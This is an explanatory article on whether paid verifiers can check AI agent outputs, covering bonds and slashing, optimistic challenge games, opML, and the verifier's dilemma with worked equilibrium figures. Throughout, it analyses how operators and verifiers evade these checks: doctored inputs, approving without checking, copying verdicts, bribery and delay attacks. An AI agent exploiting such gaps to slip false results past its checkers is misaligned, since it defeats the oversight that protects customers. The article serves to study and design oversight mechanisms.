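# Can paid verifiers be trusted to check nondeterministic AI agent behavior?

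## What is a paid verifier of AI agents asked to check?

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that carries out a task over many steps. It reads documents, calls other software, sends messages and sometimes moves money. A customer who hires an agent from a stranger can't easily tell whether it did the job properly. Paid verification is one proposed remedy. The operator, who runs the agent, posts the agent's result and puts down a deposit. Third parties called verifiers (many sources write "validators") earn money by checking results for faults. When a check establishes a fault, the operator loses some or all of the deposit.

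The arrangement comes from blockchains, which are ledgers that many computers maintain together without a central administrator. On many of them, a computer must lock up money, called its stake or bond, before it may vote on new entries. In the Tendermint family of blockchains, which *SoK* (2026) surveys, a voter loses part of its bond if it provably misbehaves, chiefly by signing two conflicting blocks of entries. This penalty is called slashing. According to *Too Late to Slash* (2026), the evidence in most current blockchains is just the two signatures, which a program can compare with very little computation and no human judgment.

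An AI agent's mistake leaves no such trace, so somebody has to work to find it and somebody else has to pay for that work. This raises the question of whether the checker actually looked, which never arises with a pair of signatures.

### One insurance claim, in figures

Suppose an operator runs an agent that settles household insurance claims. For each claim, the agent reads the policy, the photographs of the damage and the repair invoice, decides what the insurer owes, and orders the payment. A dishonest operator could make money by getting an inflated claim paid and splitting the payout with the claimant.

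| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Operator's fee for settling a claim | $10 |
| Cost of one check | $2 |
| Operator's bond | $1,000 |
| Part of a slashed bond that goes to the successful challenger | $500 |
| Part that the system burns (destroys) | $500 |
| Gain to the operator from a false result that nobody detects | $5,000 |
| Gain to the operator from a false result that somebody detects | nothing |

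Burning prevents an operator who sees a challenge coming from raising the same challenge first from a second account and recovering the whole bond. The $1,000 bond is a fifth of the $5,000 prize, so an operator who expects to escape detection half the time makes an average of $2,000 on a false claim (half of $5,000, less half of $1,000), compared with $10 on an honest one. Slashing would deter this operator only if detection were very likely.

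The simplest way to check is re-execution, which means running the same computation again and comparing the results. Doing that for every claim would add $2 to each $10 job, so many designs use optimistic verification instead. A posted result stands unless someone disputes it within a fixed period, called the challenge window. A contributor to the forum thread *ERC-8004*, which concerns a draft standard for agents, compared this with the alternatives using an example in which Alice buys a job from Bob and locks up the payment. Bob could receive the payment when a group of voters approves his result, when a third party that Alice and Bob both trust has rerun the job, or when he supplies proof from secure hardware. Under optimistic verification, he receives it after a set time unless Alice objects.

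Whether any of this keeps people honest depends on what each side expects of the other. Economists call it an equilibrium when neither side could do better by changing only its own behaviour. An operator who always cheats and a verifier who always checks are not in equilibrium, because the operator loses $1,000 every time and would do better by being honest. The designer wants an equilibrium in which the operator is honest, but much of the analysis reaches one by assuming that the verifier's behaviour is fixed, even though the verifier is also motivated by money. *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference* (Shang, Yu and Chen, 2026) works out in detail when an operator gains by cheating, starting from a baseline with an honest verifier whose audits are always right. *It Takes Two* (Zhao, Chen and Zhou, 2024) criticises several earlier studies of blockchain verification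 for likewise taking the verifiers' credibility for granted.

### Who is building it

Much of the activity is around Ethereum, a blockchain that also runs programs. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025), in *ERC-8004*, proposed three public registries for agents, covering identity, customer feedback and independent checks. In a later version of the standard, Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, an agent's owner can request a check by verifiers who rerun the job with their own stake at risk, or a check that uses a cryptographic proof, secure hardware or a trusted judge. The result is a number from 0 to 100. The standard lets whoever builds on it decide how to pay and punish verifiers.

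The standard went live on 29 January 2026. By 13 May, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) had counted more than 170,000 registered agents on three blockchains in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, but only 3% to 15% of them, depending on the chain, had a valid registration file and a live service. They found no confirmed deployment of the registry for independent checks, the part of the standard that matters most here, on any of the three main networks.

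*ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026) is a draft design in which a client locks up the payment for a job and a single "evaluator" decides whether the agent's provider receives it. Companies are targeting particular uses. *EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) lists insurance claims, rulings for prediction markets (venues for betting on events) and trading bots among the jobs for its network of bonded operators. Gensyn runs Delphi, a prediction market where AI models settle the bets and AI agents do some of the trading, and its *Building Delphi* describes the market as live. GenLayer's verifiers each consult a different language model and then vote. EigenCloud launched a service for running whole agents, with Coinbase among the early builders. The first release relies on secure hardware and leaves staked security for later.

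### Execution, correctness and conduct

A paid verifier may be asked to check an AI agent's execution, correctness or conduct. If the agent settles an insurance claim for a burst pipe, checking execution means confirming that the operator ran the promised model on the stated input. Checking correctness means confirming that the insurer owed the money, and checking conduct means confirming that the agent behaved acceptably on the way to its decision. Product descriptions tend to use "verifiable" for all three without distinguishing them, and most of the engineering so far addresses execution.

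Providers have a motive to cheat on execution. A provider that bills by the amount of text can serve some requests with a smaller model at the price of the large one, and Arbitrum Foundation's *The agent economy has a verification problem* points out that the customer has no way to know. Checking execution also takes less computation than it used to. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *VeriLLM*, report that it takes about 1% of the original computation, because a verifier who already has the full answer can process it in one pass instead of generating it word by word.

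Such a check is narrow. *Trust, but Verify* (Yuan, Campoy and colleagues, 2025) describes one designed for Gaia, a network of people who serve language models from their own computers. Paid verifiers would put the same questions to every machine in a group and flag those whose answers lie far from the rest. A flagged machine may face suspension or, if malicious, slashing. In a trial with three models, 20 factual questions and 25 repetitions of each, the average distance between two models' answers was 32 to 65 times the largest scatter within any one model's answers. The question that separated the models most widely was who wrote *Romeo and Juliet*. The measure detects which model produced the wording, not whether the answer is true. If every machine in the group runs the right model and that model has a fact wrong, the check will not flag any of them for the error.

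In the pipe example, the policy excludes slow leaks, and the plumber noted on the second page of the invoice that the pipe had been dripping for months. The model misses the line and approves the claim. A verifier reruns the same model on the same documents and gets the same approval, character for character. The model was executed correctly, but the insurer has paid money it did not owe. A more exact rerun is more certain to repeat the mistake. Alves and colleagues define the integrity of an output as this match with the declared model and request.

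The documents may also be false. If the operator feeds the agent a doctored invoice, an honest rerun on that invoice will agree with the original. Delphi, a working information markets platform, has the same gap. The Block's *a16z crypto-backed Gensyn launches Delphi, an AI-settled information markets platform* reports that a market's creator picks the AI model in advance and cannot change it afterwards, and that anyone can rerun the model's reasoning. But Gensyn's *How AI Settlement Works* explains that when such a reproducible model settles a bet on rainfall, the creator looks up the figure on a weather site by hand. A rerun can confirm what the model concluded from that figure, but not whether the figure is correct.

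Sometimes there is no agreed right answer to check against. Dina (2026) reported in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* that in June 2026 a $345 million market on an Iran peace deal on Polymarket, another prediction-market site, was stuck on whether an interim agreement counted as "permanent" peace. Insurance policies also contain many words that can be interpreted in different ways.

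Checking an agent's conduct is a separate task. The agent might reach the right decision on the pipe after forwarding the claimant's medical file to a repair firm, or after buying a credit report that nobody authorised. The final decision would not reveal either action. A verifier would need a trustworthy log of every tool call, payment and message, plus a rule about which of them were acceptable. EigenCloud sells separate products for what an agent executed, the data it consumed and the model's computation. A contributor to the *ERC-8004* thread similarly distinguished between what information went in, who authorised which action, and whether a given proof is valid. Even a complete log only records what the agent did. Ethereum's standard states that it cannot guarantee that an agent's advertised capabilities work or are free of malice.

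The distinction also affects which gains from cheating count. The operator in the example can save at most part of a $10 fee by swapping in a cheaper model, but can gain $5,000 from a false settlement. A check on execution would stop the operator from getting that settlement by tampering with the model, but not by using a doctored invoice, which requires no change to the model. Shang and colleagues, like most of this literature, measure the gain from cheating as the computing cost saved. A $1,000 bond is far larger than that saving, but only a fifth of the fraudulent payout.

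### Four ways for a verifier to fail

Whichever of these a customer pays a verifier to check, the verifier can cheat, most simply by approving without checking. This saves the verifier $2, and the approval is usually right because most operators are honest most of the time. Some payment rules encourage verifiers to approve without checking. In the reference code for ERC-8183, the evaluator's optional fee comes out of the client's money only if the evaluator approves the job. If the evaluator rejects it, the client gets a full refund and the evaluator earns nothing.

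If verdicts are public as they come in, a verifier can also wait, copy the majority's verdict and collect the same pay. Wang and colleagues rightly treat this as a separate attack, because five matching approvals may then reflect only one actual check.

Verifiers can also be bribed or collude with one of the parties. In the example, a verifier who exposes a false settlement collects $500, but the operator keeps $6,000 if the verifier stays silent, made up of the $5,000 gain and the $1,000 bond. Any bribe between $500 and $6,000 leaves both of them better off. *Quantum-Resilient Decentralized AI Economies* (2026) lists this among the main incentive risks, and Crapis and colleagues admit that a malicious evaluator under their draft can approve or reject work at will, with no appeal. A client who wants the work for free could also collude with the verifier to have it rejected. Outside AI, Vigna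 (2026), in *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines*, reported on a lawsuit alleging that Polymarket's process for settling the truth is open to manipulation.

The last failure is a false alarm raised to collect a reward. A bounty for finding faults also gives verifiers a reason to invent them. This is pointless if a program can test the alleged fault. But if a vote decides, the voters may profit from upholding the accusation. In EigenAI's design, for example, challengers and verifiers share in the slashed bond. Verifiers might also just guess when a system plants deliberate errors and pays them for finding those errors. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) discourages this by using two types of planted error, so that a blind guess names the wrong type half the time, and by making the penalty for a wrong guess larger than the reward for a right one.

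An honest error is none of these. The verifier spends the $2, reads the file, reports what the check showed, and is wrong. Perhaps two honest machines gave slightly different outputs, or the verifier also missed the second page of the invoice. Heavier penalties can discourage laziness and corruption, but to a careful verifier they are mostly a tax. *TRUST* (2025), a proposal for paying people to audit the reasoning of language models, puts this into the pay formula. An honest auditor with error rate ε expects

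(1 − ε)R − εsP

per item, where R is the reward for a correct vote, P the penalty, and s the chance that an incorrect vote draws the penalty. Take a verifier who errs one time in twenty, with a $3 reward, a $100 penalty and a one-in-five chance of incurring it after an error. The expected pay is $2.85 less $1, or $1.85. The check costs $2. This verifier loses money by being honest, and would do better to quit or to stop looking.

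Punishing only deliberate failures would help, but the verdict alone does not show whether a failure was deliberate. An approval of the dripping-pipe claim looks the same whether the verifier skipped the check, copied a neighbour, took the operator's money or overlooked a line of the invoice. *TRUST* (2026), a later version of the auditing proposal, defines an "incorrect" vote as one that disagrees with the consensus. If four verifiers approve the claim and a fifth rejects it after reading the whole invoice, the fifth risks being slashed.

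## How does a challenge game expose a false result?

A vote can punish the only verifier who did the work, but a challenge game lets that verifier win against any number of opponents, provided the disagreement is about what a program produced from a given input. Its main use so far is in optimistic rollups, which are cheaper blockchains built on top of Ethereum. A rollup processes transactions on its own computers, then posts the transaction data and a claim about the resulting balances to Ethereum. Ethereum accepts the claim after about a week, without recomputing the balances, unless somebody disputes it. *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* (2025) put the value secured by the three leading rollups, Arbitrum, Base and Optimism, at more than $30 billion in February 2025.

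### Halving the disagreement

Any computation is a sequence of machine states. The starting state holds the program and its input, and a fixed rule called the step function turns each state into the next. The whole sequence is the trace. A long trace would not fit on Ethereum, so the parties post hashes instead, which are short fingerprints that nobody can feasibly forge. The basic game, as Alvarez, Arneson and colleagues (2024), in *BoLD*, describe it, has five moves:

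1. The operator posts a fingerprint of the final state. A verifier who has rerun the computation and reached a different final state challenges it.
2. The operator posts a fingerprint of the state halfway through.
3. The challenger compares this with its own trace. If the halfway states match, it disputes the second half. If they differ, it disputes the first half.
4. The two sides repeat moves 2 and 3 on the disputed half until only one step is left.
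5. The operator submits the data for that step, and a contract (a program stored on Ethereum) executes it. If the result matches the operator's claim, the operator wins. Otherwise the challenger wins.

In every round, the two sides agree on the first state of the disputed stretch and disagree on the last, so they must first disagree at some step in between. A dishonest operator can choose where to put the false step but can't remove it. If the operator posts the true halfway state, the false step is in the second half. If the operator posts a false one, the first half contains a false step.

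Suppose the agent's work on the burst-pipe claim takes 2^40 steps, about 1.1 trillion, and the operator has tampered with the run to turn a rejection into an approval. Each round halves the number of disputed steps, leaving about 550 billion after one round, about a million after 20, and one after 40. The contract then executes that single instruction, such as adding two numbers. A computation twice as long would need only one more round. If the operator posts 15 intermediate states at a time, each round splits the disputed steps into 16 pieces, and the game takes 10 rounds instead of 40.

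Each side has a clock that runs during its turn, as in chess. A side that runs out of time loses, so an operator can't escape by refusing to answer. But an attacker might try to run down an honest player's clock by keeping that player's messages off the blockchain, for instance by buying the space they would occupy. Alvarez and colleagues therefore set each clock to the longest plausible period of such censorship, about a week on Ethereum, plus the few hours an honest player needs to make its moves. Computing time accounts for very little of the seven-day wait.

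### What the game needs

The procedure depends on five conditions, and an AI agent can fail any of them.

- **An agreed starting state.** For the pipe claim, this means the model, its instructions and the documents. A forged invoice would be part of that state, so the game could not expose it. Replies from websites and other outside services also have to enter as recorded inputs, because the contract cannot repeat a web search.
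- **A step function with one correct output.** If two honest machines can get different results from the same step, an honest operator can lose.
- **A referee able to run one step.** Ethereum can do this. Bitcoin has a much more restricted scripting language and keeps no program state, which is why *BATTLE for Bitcoin* (2025) had to design a separate dispute protocol for it.
- **Available data.** A verifier who cannot get the input cannot compute a trace to compare. Rollups publish their transactions, but an insurer could hardly publish a claimant's medical file.
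- **One honest checker.** Somebody has to do the rerun, notice the difference, be online, have enough money to play, and get messages through to the contract.

When all five hold, one honest checker is enough, because the contract tests the disputed step itself instead of counting votes. If four verifiers endorse a false result and one challenges it, the contract still finds the error. This property is sometimes called any-trust, whereas a vote requires majority trust. *opML* (Conway, So and colleagues, 2024), a design for disputing the output of neural networks, calculates how much this helps. If each of m verifiers is malicious with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one is honest is 1 − p^m. With ten verifiers and p = 0.5, that is 99.9%, compared with a 38% chance that most of them are honest.

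The formula counts verifiers as honest only if they actually check. It also treats them as independent, but ten verifiers who all find a $2 check not worth doing will all skip it. *Looking for Attention* (2025) makes the related criticism that research on dispute games has focused on making disputes fast and cheap while assuming that someone diligent is there to start one.

The challenge game also wouldn't help the verifier who read the second page of the plumber's invoice. The operator's trace contains no false step, so if that verifier challenged the approval, they would lose the dispute and any bond posted for it.

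### From cloud servers to neural networks

The idea is older than rollups. *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2011) considers a customer with a weak computer who rents several cloud servers and doesn't trust any of them. The customer acts as referee, and the protocol identifies the right answer if at least one server is honest. The number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the computation's length. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum also built a prototype, Quin, that worked on ordinary Windows programs.

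A blockchain has no customer whom everybody trusts, so Teutsch and Reitwießner (2017), in *A scalable verification solution for blockchains*, made Ethereum the referee. They had arrived at much the same game independently and called their system Truebit. They did not accept the assumption of one honest server, arguing that probably nobody in an open system of strangers would keep checking without pay. Truebit therefore combined the game with deliberate errors and prizes for finding them.

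*Arbitrum* (Kalodner, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2018) instead kept the assumption that at least one verifier is honest. Whoever creates a program names a set of managers to monitor it, and other people should use the program only if they trust at least one of them. The surest way for users to have a manager they trust is to serve as one themselves. Kalodner confirmed in a forum post, *Introducing Arbitrum, a new layer 2 solution*, that if all the managers are dishonest, they can do whatever they like with the program. The designers also built their own virtual machine, a simulated computer with a simple instruction set, to make the final step easy to check. The proof of a single step was usually about 200 bytes long.

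Neural networks are hard to fit into this scheme. Conway and colleagues note that multiplying two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices directly on Ethereum would exceed the computation limit for one block of transactions, and a language model performs many such multiplications. A neural network's results can also vary from machine to machine, because computers normally store fractions in floating-point form and round after each operation. This means (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), so chips that add numbers in a different order can get different final digits, and one differing digit is enough to cause a dispute in a bisection game.

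opML removes the variation at its source. It fixes the seed of the random number generator and uses fixed-point arithmetic, which stores fractions as whole numbers with a set number of decimal or binary places. Whole numbers add up to the same total in any order. Where floating-point numbers remain, opML does the rounding in software that behaves identically on every machine. Conway and colleagues concede that fixed-point arithmetic can make a model slightly less accurate.

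opML then compiles the same source code twice. One version runs at full speed on graphics chips. The other runs on a small virtual machine with the MIPS instruction set, which a contract can imitate one instruction at a time. The virtual machine is slow because it cannot use a graphics chip, and it can address only 4 gigabytes of memory, while a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters takes up about 26. opML gets around both limits by splitting the game into two stages. In the first, the two sides treat the network as a chain of large operations and find the first one on which they disagree, still computing at full speed. In the second, they rerun only that operation in the virtual machine, loading the data it needs piece by piece, and search for the faulty instruction.

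A trace of 2^40 instructions might have 2^10 operations of 2^30 instructions each. Finding the operation takes 10 rounds and finding the instruction takes 30, so the total is still 40, but the slow machine has to run only one operation instead of 1,024. This let opML handle the 7-billion-parameter model on an ordinary PC with 32 gigabytes of memory. opML used a purpose-built engine instead of standard software such as PyTorch. An operator who runs an agent on standard software and mixed hardware does not automatically get exact agreement, and some later designs tolerate small differences instead.

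### Bonds and delay

The operator and the verifier both risk money. *Incentive Non-Compatibility of Optimistic Rollups* (Landis, 2023) analyses a version in which a verifier loses a bond if its challenge fails and receives half of the operator's bond if it succeeds. The other half is burned. Truebit also gives challengers at most half. The original Arbitrum gave the winner half and paid the rest to the computers that maintain the underlying blockchain.

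In the insurance example, an operator who challenges its own false result from a second account still loses the burned half, $500. The designer can count on only that $500 loss, because the operator can recover the other half by submitting its challenge before an honest challenger does. This is a realistic worry, and Alvarez and colleagues assume that an attacker can put its own transactions ahead of honest ones.

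Burning more would raise the cost of a failed attempt but leave less for whoever caught it. Arbitrum has gone a long way in that direction, proposing in its current system to give honest defenders 1% of the confiscated money and refund their transaction costs, partly so that they don't waste resources racing each other to make the same move. At that rate the challenger in the insurance example would get $10 instead of $500. Arbitrum counts on defenders who have their own funds on the rollup and would lose them if a false claim went through, but a stranger checking somebody else's insurance case has no such stake.

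An attacker who can't win a challenge game may still be able to delay the result. Arbitrum's first deployed protocol let each participant play only one game at a time, and a claim committed its author only to the final state. One attacker could post a false claim while accomplices backed the correct one. The accomplices would challenge the false claim one after another before any honest verifier got a turn. They would play as slowly as possible and lose on purpose by posting wrong halfway states. According to Alvarez and colleagues, N colluding accounts could cause a delay of roughly 2N challenge periods. Ten accounts could freeze withdrawals for about twenty weeks, at the price of ten bonds. Until 2025, Arbitrum dealt with this by allowing only a short list of well-known verifiers to take part.

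Its replacement, BoLD, requires every claim to commit to the entire trace. Each halfway state must come with a proof that it belongs to the claimant's original trace, so nobody can back the right answer and then defend it incorrectly. Any verifier can also make the next move, so if an honest one goes offline during a game, another can take over without knowing or trusting the first. Arbitrum switched its two main networks to BoLD on 12 February 2025 and opened disputes to anyone. A dispute now adds at most seven days, so even a last-minute challenge delays a result by no more than fourteen days in total.

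An attacker can still try to bankrupt the defenders by posting many false claims at once. Arbitrum therefore requires a bond of 3,600 ether (Ethereum's currency) to post a claim, and further bonds of 555 and 79 ether as a dispute moves to finer levels of detail. Arbitrum calculates that, with these settings, defenders need $1 for every $6.46 that attackers spend. Nehab, Coutinho de Paula and Teixeira (2024), in *Dave*, point out that an attacker about 6.5 times better funded than the defenders can therefore exhaust their funds and win. They work on a competing protocol in which the defenders' costs grow only with the logarithm of the attacker's losses. This gives more protection against rich attackers, but disputes take longer, lasting two to five challenge periods.

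Arbitrum's bond of 3,600 ether was worth about $9 million at the exchange rate used in its calculations, while the rollup's bridge to Ethereum held $3.4 billion. Arbitrum based the bond on the cost of delaying everyone's withdrawals for a week, which it put at $3.27 million, rather than on what a thief could take. The bond was less than 0.3% of that amount, compared with a fifth in the insurance example. The rollup is protected from theft because someone will almost certainly catch a false claim before any money leaves. An insurer who wanted the same protection would have to hold back each payout until the challenge window closed. If the money goes out at once, a later challenge can take the operator's bond but may not recover the $5,000.

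### How often do real disputes happen?

Disputes over real money on live rollups appear to be rare, although the evidence is mostly indirect. The game's designers, Teutsch and Reitwießner, expected high penalties to make people resort to it seldom or never. Arbitrum's *How BoLD bisection works*, which shows the public a real BoLD dispute from start to finish, replays one from a test network, where the money has no value.

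Such a record is weaker evidence than its length suggests, because strangers could not cheat or challenge for much of that time. Landis wrote in 2023 that the leading rollups had not yet opened the operator's role to outsiders. Optimism's main network had no working fault proofs until June 2024, according to The Block's *OP Mainnet implements 'fault proofs' to strengthen rollup decentralization* (2024), so the lack of disputes there before then is not evidence about the game. Arbitrum still strongly recommends that other chains using its software limit verifiers to an approved list, because it has tested the open settings only for its own main network.

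Bugs in a dispute system can also go unnoticed when disputes are rare. Hacken's *Real-World OP Fault-Proof Vulnerabilities & Fixes* describes five bugs that auditors and researchers found in Optimism's system in 2024 and early 2025, including one in the chess clock. Nobody had exploited any of them, and the developers fixed them promptly. But Optimism had few real disputes, so ordinary use was unlikely to reveal them.

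A rollup's transactions are public and anyone can recompute the balances later, so a false claim that emptied a bridge would be hard to miss. If no such claim has come to light, probably none has succeeded. The same inference would fail for insurance claims, because an inflated settlement that nobody challenged looks like any other settlement. A year without disputes might mean that the operators were honest or that nobody checked the files.

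The public record cannot show whether verifiers are checking results, because a check that confirms a result leaves no trace. Optimism's challenger software recomputes each posted result and does nothing if the result is right, so a verifier running the software then looks the same as one who has switched it off.

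## Why would a paid verifier stop checking?

A verifier who switches off the checking software saves the cost of running it and loses nothing as long as operators are honest. But if no verifier checks, operators can profit by cheating. Luu, Teutsch and colleagues named this problem the verifier's dilemma in *Demystifying Incentives in the Consensus Computer* (2015). They were writing about miners, the computers that competed to add the next block to Bitcoin or Ethereum. The rules required miners to check earlier blocks before building on them, but checking used resources, and Luu and colleagues argued that a rational miner had good reason to accept blocks unchecked. Alharby, Lunardi and colleagues noted in *Data-Driven Model-Based Analysis of the Ethereum Verifier's Dilemma* (2020) that Ethereum paid its miners nothing for verifying.

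On 4 July 2015, a small Bitcoin miner with outdated software produced an invalid block. Miners with about half of the network's computing power were not fully checking blocks at the time, and the invalid branch grew to six blocks. Several large miners lost more than $50,000 of income by building on that branch, although they had announced that they would enforce the rule the invalid block broke.

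Paying verifiers a bounty for each fault they find does not remove the problem. *Great post from Ed Felten on why verifiers are hard*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, summarizes the argument made by Felten, one of Arbitrum's designers: "If cops are paid per crime solved, there will be no police." A police force that deterred all crime would earn nothing and disband, and crime would return.

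### Why honesty on both sides cannot last

Zhao and colleagues turned the dilemma into a theorem. It covers any system that meets three conditions:

- A verifier can report only one of two things, such as "success" or "fail".
- An honest result always passes an honest check.
- Checking costs something.

Under these conditions, no payment rule can produce a pure equilibrium (one in which nobody randomises) where the operator and the verifiers are all honest. If everyone were honest, a verifier who checked would always report success. A verifier who reported success without checking would collect the same payment and save the $2. Any verifier would therefore do better to stop checking, so universal honesty is not an equilibrium.

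The sizes of the payments do not matter here. A $3 fee per claim would more than cover the cost of a check, but a verifier would collect it whether or not it checked. A $1 million penalty for approving a false result would not give the verifier a reason to check either, as long as there were no false results to approve.

The theorem no longer applies if a designer breaks one of its conditions. Attention challenges do this by requiring more than a yes or no. They are random requests that a verifier can answer only after doing the check. The nondeterminism of AI agents may break another condition unintentionally, because an honest rerun can produce a different output. Reporting "success" without checking would then no longer be a perfect substitute for checking, but honest operators would face false alarms.

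Cheating can still be rare under the theorem. With a $500 reward and a check that costs $2, a verifier breaks even when one claim in 250 is false. If only one in 10,000 were false, the reward would have to be $20,000 for the verifier to break even, which is twenty times the operator's bond. Zhao and colleagues make the general point that no fixed reward can cover the cost of checking as the share of cheaters approaches zero. Bounties and penalties can therefore reduce cheating but not eliminate it.

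### How often each side cheats or checks

Mamageishvili and Felten (2023), in *Incentive Schemes for Rollup Validators*, calculated how much cheating remains. Their basic model has one operator and one verifier, who each choose without seeing the other's choice. C is the cost of a check, U is the operator's gain from an undetected false result, and L is the verifier's loss in that case. R is both the operator's bond and the reward for catching a false result. Mamageishvili and Felten acknowledge that real systems burn part of the bond, as the insurance example does, so the last column below keeps the $1,000 bond and the $500 reward separate. The column also leaves out the operator's $10 fee, which would barely change the results.

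| Operator | Verifier | Verifier's payoff | Operator's payoff | Insurance example (verifier, operator) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Checks | −C | 0 | −$2, $0 |
| Honest | Does not check | 0 | 0 | $0, $0 |
| Cheats | Checks | R − C | −R | $498, −$1,000 |
| Cheats | Does not check | −L | U | $0, $5,000 |

In every row, one side can do better by changing its choice. If the operator is honest and the verifier checks, the verifier can save $2 by stopping. Once the verifier stops, the operator can gain $5,000 by cheating. The verifier can then earn $498 by checking again, and once it does, the operator can avoid losing $1,000 by returning to honesty.

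What remains is a mixed equilibrium, in which each side randomises at a rate that leaves the other with nothing to gain by changing. Let π be the share of claims on which the operator cheats. The verifier is indifferent between checking and not checking when

π(R − C) + (1 − π)(−C) = −πL, which gives π = C/(R + L).

Let α be the share of claims that the verifier checks. The operator is indifferent between cheating and honesty when

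−αR + (1 − α)U = 0, which gives α = U/(R + U).

These formulas assume that a check costs less than R + L. Otherwise the verifier would never check.

In the insurance example, L is zero because nobody penalises a verifier for undiscovered fraud. The operator therefore cheats on 2/500 of claims, or 0.4%, and the verifier checks 5,000/6,000 of all claims, or 83%. A false settlement gets through when the operator cheats and the verifier does not check, which happens on about 1 claim in 1,500 (0.4% × 1/6). At $5,000 each, these frauds cost an average of $3.33 per claim, more than the $2 per claim it would cost to check every one.

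Operators and verifiers don't have to choose at random for this to happen, because the rates can also describe a large population of them. If more than one claim in 250 were false, checking would be profitable and more verifiers would do it, and if fewer were false, some would stop. But reaching these rates requires each side to know roughly what the other is doing, and an operator can't see a check that finds nothing wrong.

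Each side's rate depends on the other side's payoffs. If a check cost $1 instead of $2, the operator would cheat half as often, but the verifier would check no more often. If the prize for fraud rose from $5,000 to $50,000, the operator would cheat just as often, but the verifier would check 98% of claims instead of 83%. If the bond rose from $1,000 to $5,000 and half still went to the challenger, cheating would fall from 0.4% to 0.08%, but checking would also fall, from 83% to 50%. Undetected fraud would therefore drop only from 1 claim in 1,500 to 1 in 2,500.

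A penalty for missing a fraud would also help. If L were $500, the operator would cheat on 0.2% of claims instead of 0.4%. But someone has to discover the fraud before the penalty can apply, and a false insurance settlement may never be discovered.

Mamageishvili and Felten also found that, with such a penalty, raising the operator's bond can increase undetected fraud. With no bond, a failed fraud costs the operator nothing, so the operator cheats every time and the verifier checks every time to avoid the penalty. No fraud succeeds, but the constant disputes cause delays. As the bond rises, the verifier checks less often. Undetected fraud increases until the bond reaches √(UL), then decreases as the bond rises further. Liu and Zeng (2025), in *Games in Public Announcement*, recommend a smaller operator bond in their model with many verifiers, where verifiers who miss a fraud that someone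 else catches also pay a penalty. Without such a penalty, as in the insurance example, a larger bond always reduces undetected fraud.

Paying verifiers for approvals slightly increases cheating. In Liu and Zeng's model with one verifier, the verifier receives a sum T whenever a result becomes final, and loses that payment if it exposes the result as false. The cheating rate becomes C / (R − T), where R is the challenger's reward. If a verifier earned $100 for each approved claim, the operator would cheat on 2/400 of claims, or 0.5%.

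The verifier in the basic insurance example makes no profit, because the $500 it earns from one false claim in 250 only covers the cost of the 250 checks. Mamageishvili and Felten leave out the cost of setting up as a verifier. Anyone who had to recover that cost, or wanted a return on a locked-up bond, would need other income to stay in business.

### Do more verifiers help?

It seems natural to add verifiers, since a challenge game needs only one of them to notice a false result. Mamageishvili and Felten extended their model to n verifiers who decide simultaneously whether to check and share the reward equally if several catch the same fraud. An operator deciding whether to cheat cares only about the chance that at least one of them is looking. In an equilibrium where every verifier checks at the same rate, the chance that nobody looks is therefore

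(1 − α)ⁿ = R/(R + U),

which does not depend on n. Each added verifier leads the others to check less often, by just enough to leave the total chance of detection where it was.

Their numerical example is a rollup that holds $1 billion. The operator posts a $1 million bond, each verifier posts a $100,000 bond, and checking costs $1.

| Verifiers | Chance that each one checks | False claims per million | Chance that all miss a false claim |
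|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 0.91 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 2 | 96.8% | 1.9 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 4 | 82.2% | 3.3 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 8 | 57.8% | 4.6 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 12 | 43.7% | 5.3 | about 1 in 1,000 |

Verifiers who expect to share the reward need more fraud to make checking worthwhile, so false claims become more common. Mamageishvili and Felten give two rates for twelve verifiers, 5.3 and 3.4 false claims per million. Their formula yields the higher rate if a verifier loses nothing for missing a fraud that another verifier catches, and the lower rate if that verifier loses the full $100,000.

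The probability that a false claim occurs and goes unnoticed should be about a thousandth of either rate, or 3.4 per billion at the lower rate. Mamageishvili and Felten print 3.445 per million, the result of multiplying by the 0.999 chance that somebody checks instead of the 0.001 chance that nobody does. Their advice to use as few verifiers as possible still holds after the correction, but the number of verifiers matters much less. Twelve verifiers let through about four to six times as many false claims as one does, while the printed figure implies nearly 4,000 times as many.

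That difference may be worth accepting for the sake of reliability. If the only verifier goes offline, every false claim gets through. If two of the twelve go offline unexpectedly, the chance that the other ten all miss a false claim rises only to about 3 in 1,000.

The result is worse in the insurance example, because its bond is small relative to the prize but large relative to the cost of a check. With ten verifiers, each would check only 16% of claims, and one false claim in six would get past all ten, the same share that a single verifier would miss. The operator would cheat on about 0.8% of claims, compared with 0.4% with one verifier. Undetected fraud would therefore rise from 1 claim in 1,500 to about 1 in 760, even though the ten verifiers together would do twice as many checks as one.

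Conway and colleagues calculated that ten verifiers would provide 99.9% security, but their calculation accounts for malicious verifiers and not lazy ones. In the insurance example, ten non-malicious verifiers would catch only 83% of false claims, because each would rely on the others to check.

Conway and colleagues address this problem later in the same work. They analyze a game with one operator and one verifier and find the same cheating rate, C/(R + L), and a checking rate of (U + C) divided by (U + the operator's bond). The numerator includes C because an operator who cheats in their model also avoids the cost of the computation. Their theorem as stated has R in place of U in the denominator, but the proof has the correct formula, which again gives 83% in the insurance example. They consider this outcome undesirable and add attention challenges to change it. The 99.9% figure depends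 on an addition of this kind.

Liu and Zeng show that some verifiers may never check while others check only part of the time. Wang and colleagues list such free-riding among the attacks on paid checking of language models. In one equilibrium of the insurance example, nine of the ten verifiers never check and the tenth checks 83% of claims. None of the nine would gain by starting to check, because they would usually have to share the reward with the tenth. Only 1 claim in 1,500 would then be an undetected fraud, so the customer would be better off than with ten verifiers who each check occasionally. An observer counting registered verifiers could not tell these two situations apart.

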